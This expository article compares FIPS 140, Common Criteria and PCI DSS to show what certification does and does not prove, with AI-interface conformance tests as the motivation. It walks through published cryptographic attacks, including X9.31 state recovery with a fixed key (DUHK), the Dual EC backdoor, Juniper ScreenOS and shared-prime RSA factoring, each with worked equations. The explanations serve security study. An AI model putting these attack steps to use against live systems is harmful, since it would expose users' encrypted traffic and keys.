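# Certified but insecure: what FIPS 140, Common Criteria and PCI DSS show about conformance tests for AI interfaces

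## What a security certificate says and how the three regimes issue one

In security certification, an outside party examines a product or an organisation against a written standard, and a responsible body then endorses the result. Three of the best-known regimes cover different things. FIPS 140 is the United States federal standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys. Common Criteria is an international framework for examining IT products of almost any kind, from smart cards to firewalls. PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, applies to firms that store, process or transmit payment card data. Buyers, regulators and banks rely on all three, but certified products or firms have later proved insecure under each one.

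That record is relevant to the conformance tests that developers now publish for AI interfaces, the protocols through which an AI system exchanges messages with tools, data sources, other software or other AI systems. For example, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects AI applications to outside tools and data, has a public test suite. These suites raise the question of how much trust a pass deserves, which the older regimes have faced for decades.

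### Conformance, security and assurance

A product or firm conforms to a standard when it meets the standard's written requirements, as determined by the standard's own tests or assessment procedure. A system is secure to the extent that it resists the attacks a specified attacker can mount against it in actual use.

A home insurance policy might require an approved type of lock on the front door. A householder who fits the lock but leaves the spare key under the mat meets the requirement, though anyone who looks there can walk in. A neighbour whose old lock is not on the insurer's list fails it, even though her house would be fairly hard to burgle because she has barred the windows, bolts the door from the inside and is nearly always at home. Approved locks do stop some burglars, so conformance can be evidence of security, but how strong the evidence is depends on the list and on the rest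 of the house.

Assurance is a third idea, and people often mistake it for security. The Common Criteria define it as grounds for confidence that a product meets its functional requirements, according to *sec-certs*, Matyas and Svenda's (2026) presentation of their research project on certification documents at Masaryk University. An insurance inspector might look at the receipt for a lock, turn the key, or take the lock apart on a bench. Each check gives better grounds than the last for believing that the lock is of the approved type, but none of them shows whether there is a key under the mat.

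### FIPS 140

Before 1995 each US government office had to judge encryption products for itself, without common requirements, and vendors had to support every office in turn. On 17 July 1995 the US and Canadian authorities announced a joint Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) to replace this arrangement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security manage the programme, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) sets out its procedures.

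The US Secretary of Commerce issued the current edition, FIPS 140-3, by a notice in the Federal Register (2019). It succeeded FIPS 140-2, whose remaining certificates NIST scheduled for retirement on 21 September 2026. FIPS 140-3 is short and mostly refers to other documents, which have different authors and dates. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, the requirements are in an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and the test methods are in ISO/IEC 24759. Both come from an ISO committee, and readers normally have to buy them. NIST adds to or changes these standards through its own publications, which also list the approved algorithms. NIST also issues implementation guidance, which it revises often. Its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists a version dated 20 November 2026 with new rules for random bit generators.

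The vendor first draws the boundary of the cryptographic module, and the laboratory does not examine anything outside it. The vendor also decides the module's modes of operation and services. A module can be a whole product or one component, and NIST tells buyers they need to understand the boundary before they can judge whether the module suits them. Modules awaiting validation in late 2026 included Apple's cryptographic library, encrypting storage drives from Samsung, and a security device for postage from Pitney Bowes.

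The vendor aims for one of four security levels, which NIST describes as qualitative. The requirements span eleven areas, including interfaces, authentication, physical security, self-tests and the management of keys and other sensitive parameters. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body for hardware security, summarises the levels as they were introduced in the first edition of the standard. Level 1 requires production-grade components. Level 2 adds physical tamper detection. At Level 3, the module must authenticate operators by identity and separate the interfaces for keys from the others. Level 4 concerns stronger physical protection and resilience to accidents. A module receives a rating in each area, and the lowest is its overall level. For instance, Apple's submission for its Secure Key Store is labelled "SL2/PHY3", meaning Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security.

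Algorithm tests are the most mechanical part of the process. A separate programme feeds inputs to the vendor's implementation of an algorithm and compares the outputs with known answers. These tests cannot cover every mandatory provision of the algorithm standards, so NIST makes the laboratory responsible for confirming the rest. A correct cipher also gives little protection if an attacker can guess the key. For that reason, since April 2022 vendors have been able to obtain a separate certificate for the entropy source, the component that supplies unpredictable bits for making keys. A new module submission that needs an entropy validation must now cite an existing one.

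The vendor picks a laboratory accredited by the US National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program to examine the module. A laboratory may not test a module that it designed, built or partly owns, although it may assemble some of the vendor's documents from existing material. The test standard breaks the requirements into assertions, which are statements that must be true of the module at a given level. For each assertion, the standard lists the evidence the vendor must supply and what the tester must do. The tester reads the documentation and source code, runs the module and, where physical security matters, attacks the casing. NIST's suggested tools for this include a hammer, dental picks, a heat gun and spray coolant.

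If the module fails a requirement, the laboratory may work with the vendor until the discrepancy is gone. It sends a report to the CMVP only after that, and it risks penalties if it submits a module that does not conform. As a result, the public lists show which modules passed but not which ones failed in the laboratory.

Once the laboratory has paid NIST's fee, reviewers at NIST and the Canadian centre read its report and send back questions. They do not usually repeat the tests. In the manual, NIST describes the authorities' role as validating "the testing", which fairly describes what their signature covers. The wait can be long. On 30 November 2026, NIST had 181 modules in process, and one SK hynix storage drive had been pending review since 8 August 2025.

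At the end of the process, the authorities issue a certificate and add an entry to a public list. The entry identifies the vendor, the module, its exact versions, the tested configurations, the security level, the algorithms, the laboratory and any caveats. A public security policy accompanies the entry so that buyers can compare the module's protections with the threats they face. The entry includes no assurance that the module will withstand attack, and FIPS 140-2 itself states that conformance is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure.

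A validated module stays on the Active list for five years, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, and agencies may buy it for new systems during that time. It then becomes historical, and an agency that wants to keep using it must assess the risk itself. If someone reports a flaw before then, NIST, the Canadian centre and the laboratory investigate, and the two authorities decide whether to revoke the validation, add a caveat or do nothing. Outsiders can also file a formal inquiry, but they must cite a specific test assertion that the module fails.

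When a US federal agency decides that information needs cryptographic protection, it is legally required to use validated cryptography. NIST treats unvalidated cryptography as equivalent to plaintext, so the agency cannot rely on a library without a certificate, however good the library is. The Canadian government recommends validated modules to its departments, and private firms may choose whether to use them. Matyas and Svenda report that the programme has issued more than 5,000 certificates, of which 950 to 1,000 were active in March 2026.

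### Common Criteria

FIPS 140 can have one set of requirements because every cryptographic module does roughly the same job. In the 1990s, the governments of the United States, Canada and several European countries merged their national criteria into the Common Criteria, continuing a tradition that goes back to the Ware Report, a 1970 US Defense Department study. Because the Common Criteria cover products as different as smart cards and firewalls, they provide two catalogues of requirements. One contains functional requirements, such as rules on who may use a resource. The other contains assurance requirements, which cover how an evaluator checks the product. Whoever wants a certificate selects requirements from both, so the standard leaves open what any particular product has to do.

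The choice goes into the security target, a document that states what the product is meant to protect, against whom and under which assumptions. For a firewall, it might claim that no remote user can change the filtering rules, and assume that the device stands in a locked room under a competent administrator. Evaluators then check, as Matyas and Svenda put it, whether the reality corresponds to the theory. An attack that requires ten minutes alone with the device would not disprove the claim, because the security target assumes that attackers have no physical access.

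Vendors write their own security targets and could make them undemanding. A protection profile limits this by providing a reusable set of requirements for one class of product, which any vendor claiming conformance must adopt. Governments, buyers and industry groups write these profiles, and for some classes they also write detailed instructions for evaluators. The international technical community for network devices (ND iTC) publishes such a document for routers, switches and similar equipment, and laboratories must follow it in all evaluations within the document's scope.

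The assurance level, EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how thoroughly the evaluator examined the product. Common Criteria India, the Indian government's certification scheme, describes EAL1 as the most basic and cheapest level and EAL7 as the most stringent and expensive. A security target usually adopts one of these seven packages whole, sometimes adding a few requirements from a higher one, which is marked with a plus sign, as in "EAL4+". At EAL1, the evaluator works largely from the specification and user guidance and runs some tests. By EAL4, the evaluator also studies the design and at least part of the source code, and at EAL7 the developer must supply a formal, mathematical treatment of the design. The Indian scheme warns that a higher level means more extensive verification of the vendor's claims, not necessarily better security. An EAL4 product with narrow claims may well protect its owner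 less than an EAL2 product with broad ones.

A sponsor applies for an evaluation. *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products*, a white paper from the security testing company Secura, notes that the sponsor can be the developer or a third party. An accredited and licensed laboratory examines the product. A national scheme oversees the laboratory, reviews its findings and signs the certificate. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) runs the scheme in Germany, and its counterpart ANSSI runs the one in France. Before the laboratory starts work, the sponsor defines the product, selects the functions and the assurance level, settles the details with the scheme and prepares the evidence. The sponsor therefore determines most of what the certificate will mean.

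The certificate names the product, its version, the security target or protection profile, the assurance level and the laboratory. Under its standard wording, it applies only to that version in its evaluated configuration. It refers the reader to a longer certification report and includes a disclaimer that the scheme neither endorses nor warrants the product. Schemes normally publish the report and the security target, so buyers can find out what the assumptions were. Certificates usually stay on the international list for up to five years and then move to an archive.

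The signatories of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates, so a vendor does not have to repeat the process in each country. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains that the 2014 arrangement covers certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, which an international technical community has developed for common use. For other certificates, it covers only assurance components up to EAL2 and requirements on how the developer fixes flaws. A German certificate at EAL5 is therefore recognised only up to EAL2 in a country bound by this arrangement alone. European states recognise some higher levels among themselves.

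No general law requires vendors to obtain a Common Criteria certificate, but some buyers do. The United States, for example, requires evaluated products for certain uses in its national security systems, so a vendor without a certificate cannot compete for that business.

### PCI DSS

With PCI DSS the object of the examination changes from a product to a firm, and governments largely leave the scene. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa brought their separate security rules together in a common standard in December 2004. In 2006 they founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains it. Version 4.0.1, of June 2024, arranges the requirements in twelve groups:

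1. network security controls
2. secure configuration of systems
3. protection of stored account data
4. encryption of card data that crosses public networks
5. protection against malicious software
6. secure development and maintenance of software
7. access only for those whose job requires it
8. identification and authentication of users
9. physical access to card data
10. logging and monitoring
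11. regular security testing
12. security policies and programmes

The groups contain several hundred detailed requirements, each with a procedure for the assessor. For instance, passwords must generally have at least twelve characters, and the assessor checks this by examining configuration settings. For other requirements, the assessor reads documents, interviews staff or watches a process. Assessors may work from samples, since a retailer with a thousand shops has too many tills to inspect them all.

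All of this applies within a scope, which covers the people, processes and systems that handle card data, plus any systems that connect to them or could affect their security. The firm defines its scope and the assessor confirms it. A firm can shrink the scope considerably by separating its payment systems from the rest of its network. This lowers the cost of the assessment and, if the separation is real, also reduces the firm's exposure.

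Who assesses a merchant depends mainly on its size. The card brands sort merchants by yearly transactions, and Visa and Mastercard put those with more than six million in the top tier. These merchants need a yearly Report on Compliance. The merchant usually hires a Qualified Security Assessor, an outside specialist trained and qualified by the Council, to write it, but a large merchant may use its own staff if they have the right training. Most smaller merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire, and in many cases no outsider checks the answers. The questionnaire has several versions, and the shortest is for merchants that hand the whole payment process to a provider.

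Many firms also need external vulnerability scans at least once every three months. An Approved Scanning Vendor, again a company that the Council has qualified and the merchant pays, probes the firm's internet-facing systems for known weaknesses. A firm generally fails the scan if any weakness scores 4.0 or more on the ten-point CVSS severity scale, and it must then fix the weakness and be scanned again. The scans are largely automatic and run only from outside the firm's network. The standard has separate requirements for internal scans and for penetration tests, in which testers try to break in.

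The PCI DSS equivalent of a certificate is the Attestation of Compliance, a summary that accompanies the full report or the questionnaire. The firm uses it to declare that it met all applicable requirements as of the date of the assessment. An executive signs it, as does the outside assessor if there was one. No public authority reviews and countersigns it, as NIST does under FIPS 140 and the BSI does under Common Criteria. The report goes to the merchant's bank or the card brands and normally stays confidential, so customers and researchers cannot see what the assessor examined.

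Enforcement works through a chain of contracts. The card brands set rules for acquiring banks, which process card payments for merchants, and the banks write the same duties into their agreements with merchants. When a merchant falls short, the brand can impose a penalty on the bank, which usually passes it on to the merchant. The merchant may also face higher fees or, at worst, lose the right to accept cards. The Council itself does not issue fines. A few American states, including Nevada, have written the standard into law, but for most merchants it remains a condition of doing business with a bank.

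### The regimes side by side

| | FIPS 140 | Common Criteria | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Cryptographic module inside a boundary that the vendor draws | IT product, as the security target describes it | Firm's people, processes and systems that handle or affect card data |
| Assessor | Accredited laboratory; NIST and the Canadian centre review its report | Licensed laboratory; a national scheme reviews its findings | Qualified Security Assessor, trained internal staff or the firm itself; scanning company for external scans |
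| Duration | Five years on the Active list | Usually up to five years on the international list | Assessment yearly, external scans every three months |
| Legal or commercial effect | Mandatory for US federal agencies that need cryptography; recommended to Canadian departments | Access to certain government purchases; recognition abroad, mostly up to EAL2 | Contractual condition for accepting cards, with possible penalties through the bank |

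When a certified product or firm proves insecure, four questions help locate the fault: what the standard requires, what the certificate covers, how deeply the assessor looked, and who chose the assessor. An assessor can correctly apply a requirement that is itself weak or mistaken. An attacker can target whatever the vendor left outside the boundary, assumed away in the security target or excluded from the scope. A known-answer test, an EAL2 evaluation and a sample of configuration settings all cover much less than a determined attacker would try. In all three regimes, the vendor or the firm under examination usually chooses and pays the assessor.

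## Security flaws that the FIPS 140 standard itself permitted

The best-documented case of a weak requirement in FIPS 140 concerns the random numbers from which devices make encryption keys. Few devices can gather true randomness quickly, so most collect a short random seed and use an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator to stretch it into a long stream of bits that look random. The generator keeps an internal state, and anyone who learns that state can work out the numbers that follow, including the keys. For more than twenty years, FIPS 140 allowed a generator whose official description left out a precaution that its security depends on.

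### The X9.31 generator and its key

The design first appeared in 1985 in ANSI X9.17, an American banking standard. ANSI X9.31, a 1998 banking standard, repeated it with a stronger cipher, and engineers usually call it X9.31. Until 1998 it was the only generator approved for FIPS 140 modules.

Keller (2005), in *NIST-Recommended Random Number Generator Based on ANSI X9.31 Appendix A.2.4*, defined a version for AES, a cipher that scrambles blocks of 128 bits under a key K. Below, E(x) stands for the encryption of x under K, and D(x) for the decryption that reverses it. The sign ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, which combines two blocks bit by bit and cancels out when applied twice. The generator holds a secret state V, which starts as a random seed. For each block of output it reads a timestamp T from the clock and computes three values:

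```
I  = E(T)
R  = E(I ⊕ V)
V' = E(R ⊕ I)
```

R is the output, and V' replaces V for the next round. K stays the same throughout.

Suppose an eavesdropper knows K and sees two consecutive output blocks, R1 and R2, which the device produced at times T1 and T2. Let V now be the state between the two. The third equation gives one expression for it, and the second equation, run backwards, gives another:

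```
V = E(R1 ⊕ E(T1))
V = D(R2) ⊕ E(T2)
```

The eavesdropper lacks only the timestamps, which are easy to guess because a clock that counts microseconds has only a million possible readings in any given second. She can evaluate the two expressions only because she knows K, and she tries pairs of timestamps until the expressions agree, which gives her V. She can then compute the next outputs by guessing each new timestamp, or run the generator backwards to recover earlier ones.

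In many products an eavesdropper can see some of the random number generator's output. Internet protocols send nonces (random numbers that make each connection unique) before encryption begins, and devices often use the same generator for nonces and secret keys. SANS, a security training organisation, lists four conditions for an attack: the product uses the X9.31 generator, the generator's key is hard-coded, the product makes encryption keys directly from the output, and it sends some neighbouring output unencrypted.

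Keller's specification reserves the key K for the generator and describes V as "also kept secret". The word "also" suggests that K should be secret too, but the document does not explain how to generate K, where to store it, or whether two devices may share one, so vendors could follow it in very different ways. The encryption library libgcrypt, written from the same document, sets the key when a program first uses a generator, according to GnuPG's *Description of the FIPS X9.31 PRNG*. Other vendors wrote one key into their software and shipped the same key to every customer.

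A buyer cannot discover this by studying the output. Each device starts from its own random V, so two devices with the same K produce different streams. To anyone without K, the output of a good cipher looks like noise and will pass statistical tests of randomness. An investigator has to examine the software to find the key.

### What known-answer tests catch

The algorithm tests that NIST required could not reveal a fixed key either, because the laboratory supplied its own key. *The Random Number Generator Validation System (RNGVS)* (Bassham and Keller, 2005) describes two tests for each generator. In the Variable Seed Test, the laboratory sends the vendor a series of seeds, each differing from the previous one by one bit. The laboratory then compares the numbers that the vendor's implementation generates with the correct answers. In the Monte Carlo Test, the implementation generates 10,000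 numbers in a row from a seed, and the laboratory checks the last one. An error early in the chain will almost certainly make that number wrong.

For X9.31, the test system also sets the key and the first timestamp, because it could not otherwise predict the outputs. The test therefore does not involve the key that the product will use on a customer's network.

Within these limits the tests are useful. Bassham and Keller designed them to catch pointer errors, insufficient memory allocation, bad error handling and incorrect generator behaviour. An implementation that swapped two inputs or cut a block short would fail, and a customer might never have noticed the mistake. But the tests sample only a few of the possible inputs, and Bassham and Keller designed them to detect accidental errors, not vendors who misrepresent their products. Bassham and Keller also warn against treating a pass as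 an endorsement of a product's overall security.

### Twelve vendors with a fixed key

In *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations* (2018), Cohney, Green and Heninger looked for products with a fixed K by searching vendors' public security policies, which describe how a module handles its keys. They called the resulting attack DUHK, for "Don't Use Hard-coded Keys".

NIST had issued 2,516 certificates for products with the X9.31 generator. By 13 July 2017, 997 of them still listed support for it, and the documents for the rest no longer contained the details. Of the 997, 682 certificates from 288 vendors covered random number generation. The researchers looked for any statement by these vendors about the origin of K:

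- 127 vendors did not mention it.
- 149 described a method that the researchers accepted as safe, most often a key that the device draws from another random source when it starts.
- 12 vendors, with 40 product lines between them, described a key that appeared to stay the same for the life of the device.

| Vendor | Product | Vendor's wording about the key |
|---|---|---|
| Vocera | Cryptographic Module | "Hard-coded in the module" |
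| DeltaCrypt | FIPS Module | "Hard Coded" |
| Cisco | Aironet | "statically stored in the code" |
| BeCrypt | Cryptographic Library | "Compiled into binary" |
| Tendyron | OnKey193 | "Embedded in FLASH" |
| NeoScale | CryptoStor | "Static key, Stored in the firmware" |
| MRV Communications | LX-4000T/LX-8020S | "Stored in flash" |
| ViaSat | FlagStone Core | "Injected During Manufacture" |
| Renesas | AE57C1 | "loaded at factory" |
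| Neopost | Postal Security Devices | "Entered in factory (in tamper protected memory)" |
| TechGuard | PoliWall-CCF | "Generation: NA/Static" |
| Fortinet | FortiOS v4 | "generated external to the module" |

Some of these twelve products may not be broken. Neopost kept its key in tamper-protected memory, and if each machine had its own key, an attack would be very difficult. It is unclear from ViaSat's wording whether its devices shared a key. The researchers were able to obtain the software of only one product on the list, Fortinet's FortiOS v4, which runs firewalls and VPN gateways. A VPN (virtual private network) encrypts traffic between two sites or between an employee and an office. The number of vulnerable products could also be higher than twelve, since 127 vendors had not described the key at all.

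The researchers reverse-engineered two builds of FortiOS, one from a FortiGate 100D firewall and one for virtual machines, and found the same fixed key, K, in both. NIST had published this key as a test value alongside its validation tests. Fortinet had told buyers that the key came from outside the module, which was true only in the sense that it originally came from NIST. The researchers could not tell how the key got into FortiOS, but perhaps a programmer copied it to check the code and nobody replaced it.

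The flaw exposed VPN traffic. When two gateways set up a connection with the IKEv2 protocol, they first exchange unencrypted messages. FortiOS put 24 bytes (one and a half blocks) of raw generator output into these messages, then used the next two blocks to create the secret for that connection. The researchers needed about 2²⁶ guesses (67 million) to recover the state, which took less than a second on twelve processor cores. Recovering the connection's secret took about four more seconds on the firewall. The researchers then decrypted traffic to their own device, using only what an eavesdropper could have recorded.

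In April 2017 the researchers scanned the public internet for other vulnerable devices. Of 114,172 that presented Fortinet's default certificate, they recovered the generator's state on 23,517. Further devices identified by a software fingerprint brought the total to more than 25,000. This is not the number of VPNs they could decrypt, because their method did not extend easily to the web sessions that most of these devices had answered with. When they scanned for IKEv2 gateways, they completed the attack against only seven. But many VPN gateways do not respond to unknown clients, and the web scan could find only devices whose owners had exposed the administration page to the internet, which is not the default setting. The researchers therefore believe that the real number of vulnerable devices was considerably higher.

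Fortinet learned of the problem in October 2016 and released a fix the next month. Fortinet's advisory (2016) lists FortiOS 4.3.0 to 4.3.18 as affected, and FortiOS 5 already used a different generator. The researchers contacted Cisco in June 2017. Cisco agreed with their reading of its certification document but could not find the source code to check it, and the affected versions were no longer supported. BeCrypt replied that the only fixed key in its module was for self-tests and that its newer version no longer used X9.31. ViaSat's American branch had no record of the product, and its British branch did not answer. None of the remaining vendors gave a substantive reply.

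The practical danger was probably modest for most owners. Threatpost's *DUHK Attack Exposes Gaps in FIPS Certification* quotes Heninger saying that owners of the old software should patch it but that amateur attackers would not exploit the flaw. She thought intelligence services were more likely to be interested. *The DUHK Attack*, the project website by Cohney, Heninger and Green, reports no evidence that anyone had used the attack, but adds that victims could not detect an attack that consists only of listening.

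The researchers blame both the standard and the laboratories. Several vendors had publicly documented a known weakness, and the researchers think the laboratories should have noticed. NIST told the researchers privately that the laboratories had heavy workloads, gaps in skill and a conflict of interest, since vendors pay them. The standard still seems more at fault, because a FIPS tester works through a list of assertions, and the researchers found no description of the algorithm that called for an unpredictable key. A tester who objected to the words "Hard-coded in the module" would have had to know the research literature and argue from it.

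Green (2017), in *Attack of the week*, went further and called government cryptography certifications "largely worthless". A reader replied that FIPS at least keeps out ciphers that vendors made up and requires correct answers to the test vectors. That is a reasonable defence of the algorithm tests, but it applies less well to DUHK, where FortiOS implemented the approved algorithm with a key that anyone could look up.

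### Eighteen years from warning to removal

Cryptographers had known about the weakness since 1998, the year the X9.31 standard was published. That year, Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues (1998) examined the older X9.17 version in *Cryptanalytic Attacks on Pseudorandom Number Generators* and wrote that K must be random. They showed that an attacker who learned K could follow the generator from then on, because no later input changes K. If each timestamp held ten unknown bits, the attacker could recover the state from two outputs with about 2,000 trial encryptions. As a simple remedy, they suggested having the generator occasionally produce a new K and a new seed for itself.

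Overall, they considered the generator secure against most attacks as long as the key, K, stayed secret and the clock kept running. Few people at the time expected a vendor to publish the key. In January 2005 NIST approved the AES version, for which Keller's document gave no instruction on generating K. NIST could reasonably have kept the algorithm and added a sentence on how to do so.

In 2006 NIST published a new family of better generators in its Special Publication 800-90, but X9.31 remained popular. Cohney and colleagues count 952 certificates for the old generators between 2008 and 2016, against 1,073 for the new ones. NIST deprecated X9.31 in 2011, apparently without giving a reason, and took it off the approved list in January 2016. John Kelsey, lead author on the 1998 paper, had later joined NIST. He told the researchers that one of the first things he did there was to remove the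 X9.17 method from the drafts that led to the new publication, and that he was surprised in 2016 to find products still using it.

Cohney and colleagues suspect that NIST had little reason to correct a standard that it was already phasing out. Vendors had a reason to leave certified code alone, because changing the cryptography could mean paying for a new certification.

### Dual_EC_DRBG, where the algorithm itself was suspect

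With X9.31, a careful vendor could choose a secret key and be safe. The family of generators that NIST introduced in 2006 included one for which that kind of care was not enough. Dual_EC_DRBG, usually shortened to Dual EC, relies on elliptic curves, mathematical structures on which one can multiply a point by a number but cannot feasibly work backwards to find the number. The standard fixes two public points, P and Q. From its secret state s, the generator computes an output r and a new state s':

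```
r  = x(sQ)
s' = x(sP)
```

Here x() returns the first coordinate of a point. Somebody who knows a number d for which P = dQ can reconstruct the point sQ from the output r and multiply it by d. The result is d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, whose first coordinate is the generator's next state. The generator discards two of the 32 bytes of r, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. There is no publicly known way to do this without d, even for somebody who knows P and Q.

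Whoever chooses the points can therefore choose d at the same time and keep it as a secret backdoor. Microsoft cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson demonstrated this in 2007, and the mathematics is undisputed. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which designed the generator, allegedly knew such a d for the Q in NIST's standard. The allegation comes from a *New York Times* report of September 2013 that drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The newspaper did not name Dual EC, but its description of the weakness fits. Cohney and colleagues point out that the source document naming the generator has never been published and that outsiders cannot verify the claim.

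NIST withdrew its recommendation after the report, and in June 2015 it removed Dual EC from the standard. Until then, a vendor could have implemented Dual EC correctly, passed every known-answer test and still given somebody access to its customers' keys. Under the certification rules, a vendor who distrusted NIST's Q could not substitute its own points and keep the certificate.

### Juniper ScreenOS

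Juniper Networks used Dual EC in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen VPN devices. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS that could let an attacker decrypt VPN connections. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs what happened from dozens of old software versions.

Juniper had added Dual EC to ScreenOS in version 6.2, released in October 2008, using its own Q instead of NIST's. In 2013 it assured customers that this was safe, partly because ScreenOS used Dual EC only to feed an X9.31 generator, so raw Dual EC output would never leave the device. But in the default configuration, the loop that should have run X9.31 never ran. The loop stopped when its counter exceeded 31, and the procedure that reseeded the X9.31 generator had already set that shared counter to 32. ScreenOS therefore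 used the 32 bytes of Dual EC output that were still in the memory meant for X9.31 output.

Version 6.2 also lengthened the nonces in VPN handshakes from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes of Dual EC output to recover the state, so the old nonces would have been too short. According to Checkoway and colleagues, anyone who knew the d for Juniper's Q could have decrypted some VPN traffic from 2008 onwards. Juniper has not explained how it generated Q, and nobody outside the company can say whether anyone knew d.

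In 2012 an intruder replaced the Dual EC constant Q in Juniper's source code. They also changed the stored answer to the Dual EC known-answer test, presumably because the device would otherwise have reported a fault. This kind of self-test can catch accidental damage to the code, but it is little use against someone who can edit the expected answer. Juniper's official releases contained the altered code until December 2015. To show that the attack worked, Checkoway and colleagues put their own Q into the software of a Juniper device, updated the test answer in the same way and decrypted three types of VPN connection. The intruder's identity and the amount of traffic they read remain unknown.

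ScreenOS had a FIPS certificate for its X9.31 generator, but the laboratory had failed to notice that the generator never ran. Juniper is a mixed case because Dual EC let an intruder gain access by changing only a constant, but the product also did not work as certified. If X9.31 had processed the output as Juniper claimed, this attack would have failed.

The episode also exposes a weakness in the DUHK study's method. Reading vendors' documents can uncover weaknesses that vendors admit to, but it cannot confirm that the other 149 were safe. Cohney and colleagues quote the 2012 security policy for Juniper's SSG 140, whose file name refers to ScreenOS 6.2, as an example of safe wording. Juniper wrote there that the X9.31 seed and key came from "a variety of internal sources". The reconstruction shows that in that version Dual EC supplied both and the X9.31 generator did not normally run.

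### What NIST changed and which flaws it would catch

Removing the two algorithms was the most effective step. A module that generates random numbers with X9.31 or Dual EC no longer meets the requirements, so a laboratory can fail it without proving it insecure. The replacements are also better designed. Cohney and colleagues single out CTR_DRBG, a widely used generator that also relies on a block cipher and could suffer a similar attack if a programmer failed to update its key regularly. That would be an implementation error under the new standard, whereas X9.31 allowed a fixed key. A tester might still miss the error if the module behaves differently in test mode.

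In 2016 NIST introduced the five-year limit on certificates, partly to remove old validations. The limit would not have uncovered the fixed key in FortiOS, because a product resubmitted while X9.31 was still approved could have passed again with the same key. Expiry pushes vendors towards newer algorithms, but customers can keep using the equipment they already own. Researchers could still find thousands of vulnerable devices six years after the last major FortiOS v4 release in March 2011.

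NIST also told Cohney and colleagues that it was moving towards automated testing for all modules and wanted vendors to bear full responsibility for the security of their products. Automation reduces the laboratories' workload and discretion. It also allows more test cases and should catch more programming errors. But an automated known-answer test still needs a known key, so it would have missed the FortiOS flaw. It would also have passed a backdoored Dual EC, because the "correct" answers would have been computed with the same Q.

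The separate validation of entropy sources addresses the problem more directly, because it requires evidence that the random bits are unpredictable. Poor randomness probably explains the guessable keys on some Taiwanese identity cards. To catch the FortiOS flaw, reviewers would have needed to trace where each secret value came from, because the device could have had a good source for V while K stayed fixed. A vendor who stated, as Fortinet did, that the key came from outside the module might have avoided that examination. The check would have made no difference for Dual EC, since a perfectly random seed does not protect a generator whose Q has a known d.

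None of these measures would reliably have exposed the unused generator in ScreenOS. An algorithm test could have called the X9.31 code directly and received correct answers, even though the finished product never called it. Checkoway and colleagues recommend that reviewers measure which parts of the code actually run and trace every random number back to an approved function. Either check would probably have revealed the problem, but would have required the laboratory to examine the whole product while it was running.

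## Modes, versions and surroundings that a certificate does not cover

In the ScreenOS case, the laboratory certified a random number generator that the product never ran. Even an accurate certificate may not apply to the device a customer owns. It covers one version of a product, in one configuration and inside one boundary, and it rests on assumptions about who will use the product and where. A buyer who chooses another mode, installs an update or connects the product to something else may lose the certificate's coverage without noticing.

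### Taiwan's identity cards outside the approved mode

In 2003 Taiwan began issuing smart cards that let citizens identify themselves online, for example to file taxes or change a car registration. Each card generates its own keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. The private key is supposed to stay on the card. The Ministry of the Interior's certificate authority, MOICA, publishes the public key in an online directory.

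In March 2012 Bernstein, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, downloaded this directory, which held more than two million different 1024-bit keys. They eventually factored 184 of them. They first looked for keys that shared a prime. A card that picks 512-bit primes at random should never pick one that another card has used.

Small numbers show why a shared prime is fatal. Suppose two cards publish the products 11,413 and 12,827. To split either one into its primes, an attacker has to search, and at 1024 bits the search is far beyond an ordinary attacker. But it is easy to find the largest number that divides both products, even when they are enormous. The attacker divides the larger by the smaller, then keeps dividing by the remainder:

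```
12,827 =  1 × 11,413 + 1,414
11,413 =  8 ×  1,414 +   101
 1,414 = 14 ×    101 +     0
```

The last remainder before zero is 101, so 101 divides both products. Two ordinary divisions give the other primes, 113 and 127. The private key is a number d for which e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), where p and q are the two primes and e is a public number. If both cards use e = 11, the attacker gets:

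```
Card 1: (101 − 1)(113 − 1) = 11,200   →   d = 5,091
Card 2: (101 − 1)(127 − 1) = 12,600   →   d = 2,291
```

The attacker can now sign documents in the name of both cardholders. Either product alone would have given little away.

Bernstein and colleagues ran an efficient version of this comparison on the whole directory. It took 45 minutes on a desktop processor and broke 103 keys. Of these, 46 shared the first prime above 2⁵¹¹ + 2⁵¹⁰, which in binary is two ones followed almost entirely by zeros. Another prime appeared in seven keys and consisted mostly of the bits 001 repeated. The hardware generator on some cards had evidently got stuck in a short cycle, and the cards had then used the next prime above the generator's output.

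Once the researchers understood the fault, they could factor keys without relying on shared primes. They listed 164 primes that a stuck generator could produce from patterns of up to seven bits and tried each of them on every key. With a few longer patterns, this brought the number of factored keys to 125. Another 59 keys contained primes that departed from a pattern in some places. The researchers recovered these primes with Coppersmith's method, which can reconstruct a prime from a good guess at most of its bits. Of the 184 factored keys, 81 shared no prime with any other key, so a simple check for duplicates would have missed them.

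The German BSI had certified the Renesas chip under Common Criteria at EAL4+, and the Chunghwa Telecom card built around it had a FIPS 140-2 certificate at Level 2. The researchers' website, *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, explains how the card produced weak keys despite both certificates. The card's operating system has two modes. In FIPS mode, it checks the chip's generator for obvious failures and passes the output through a second, hash-based generator before making keys. In the other mode, it skips the checks and makes keys from the raw output.

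The second mode was known during the FIPS validation, but the card still passed. Its certificate was marked valid only when the card was "operated in FIPS mode". MOICA later estimated that about 10,000 cards had been issued in the other mode because of "human error".

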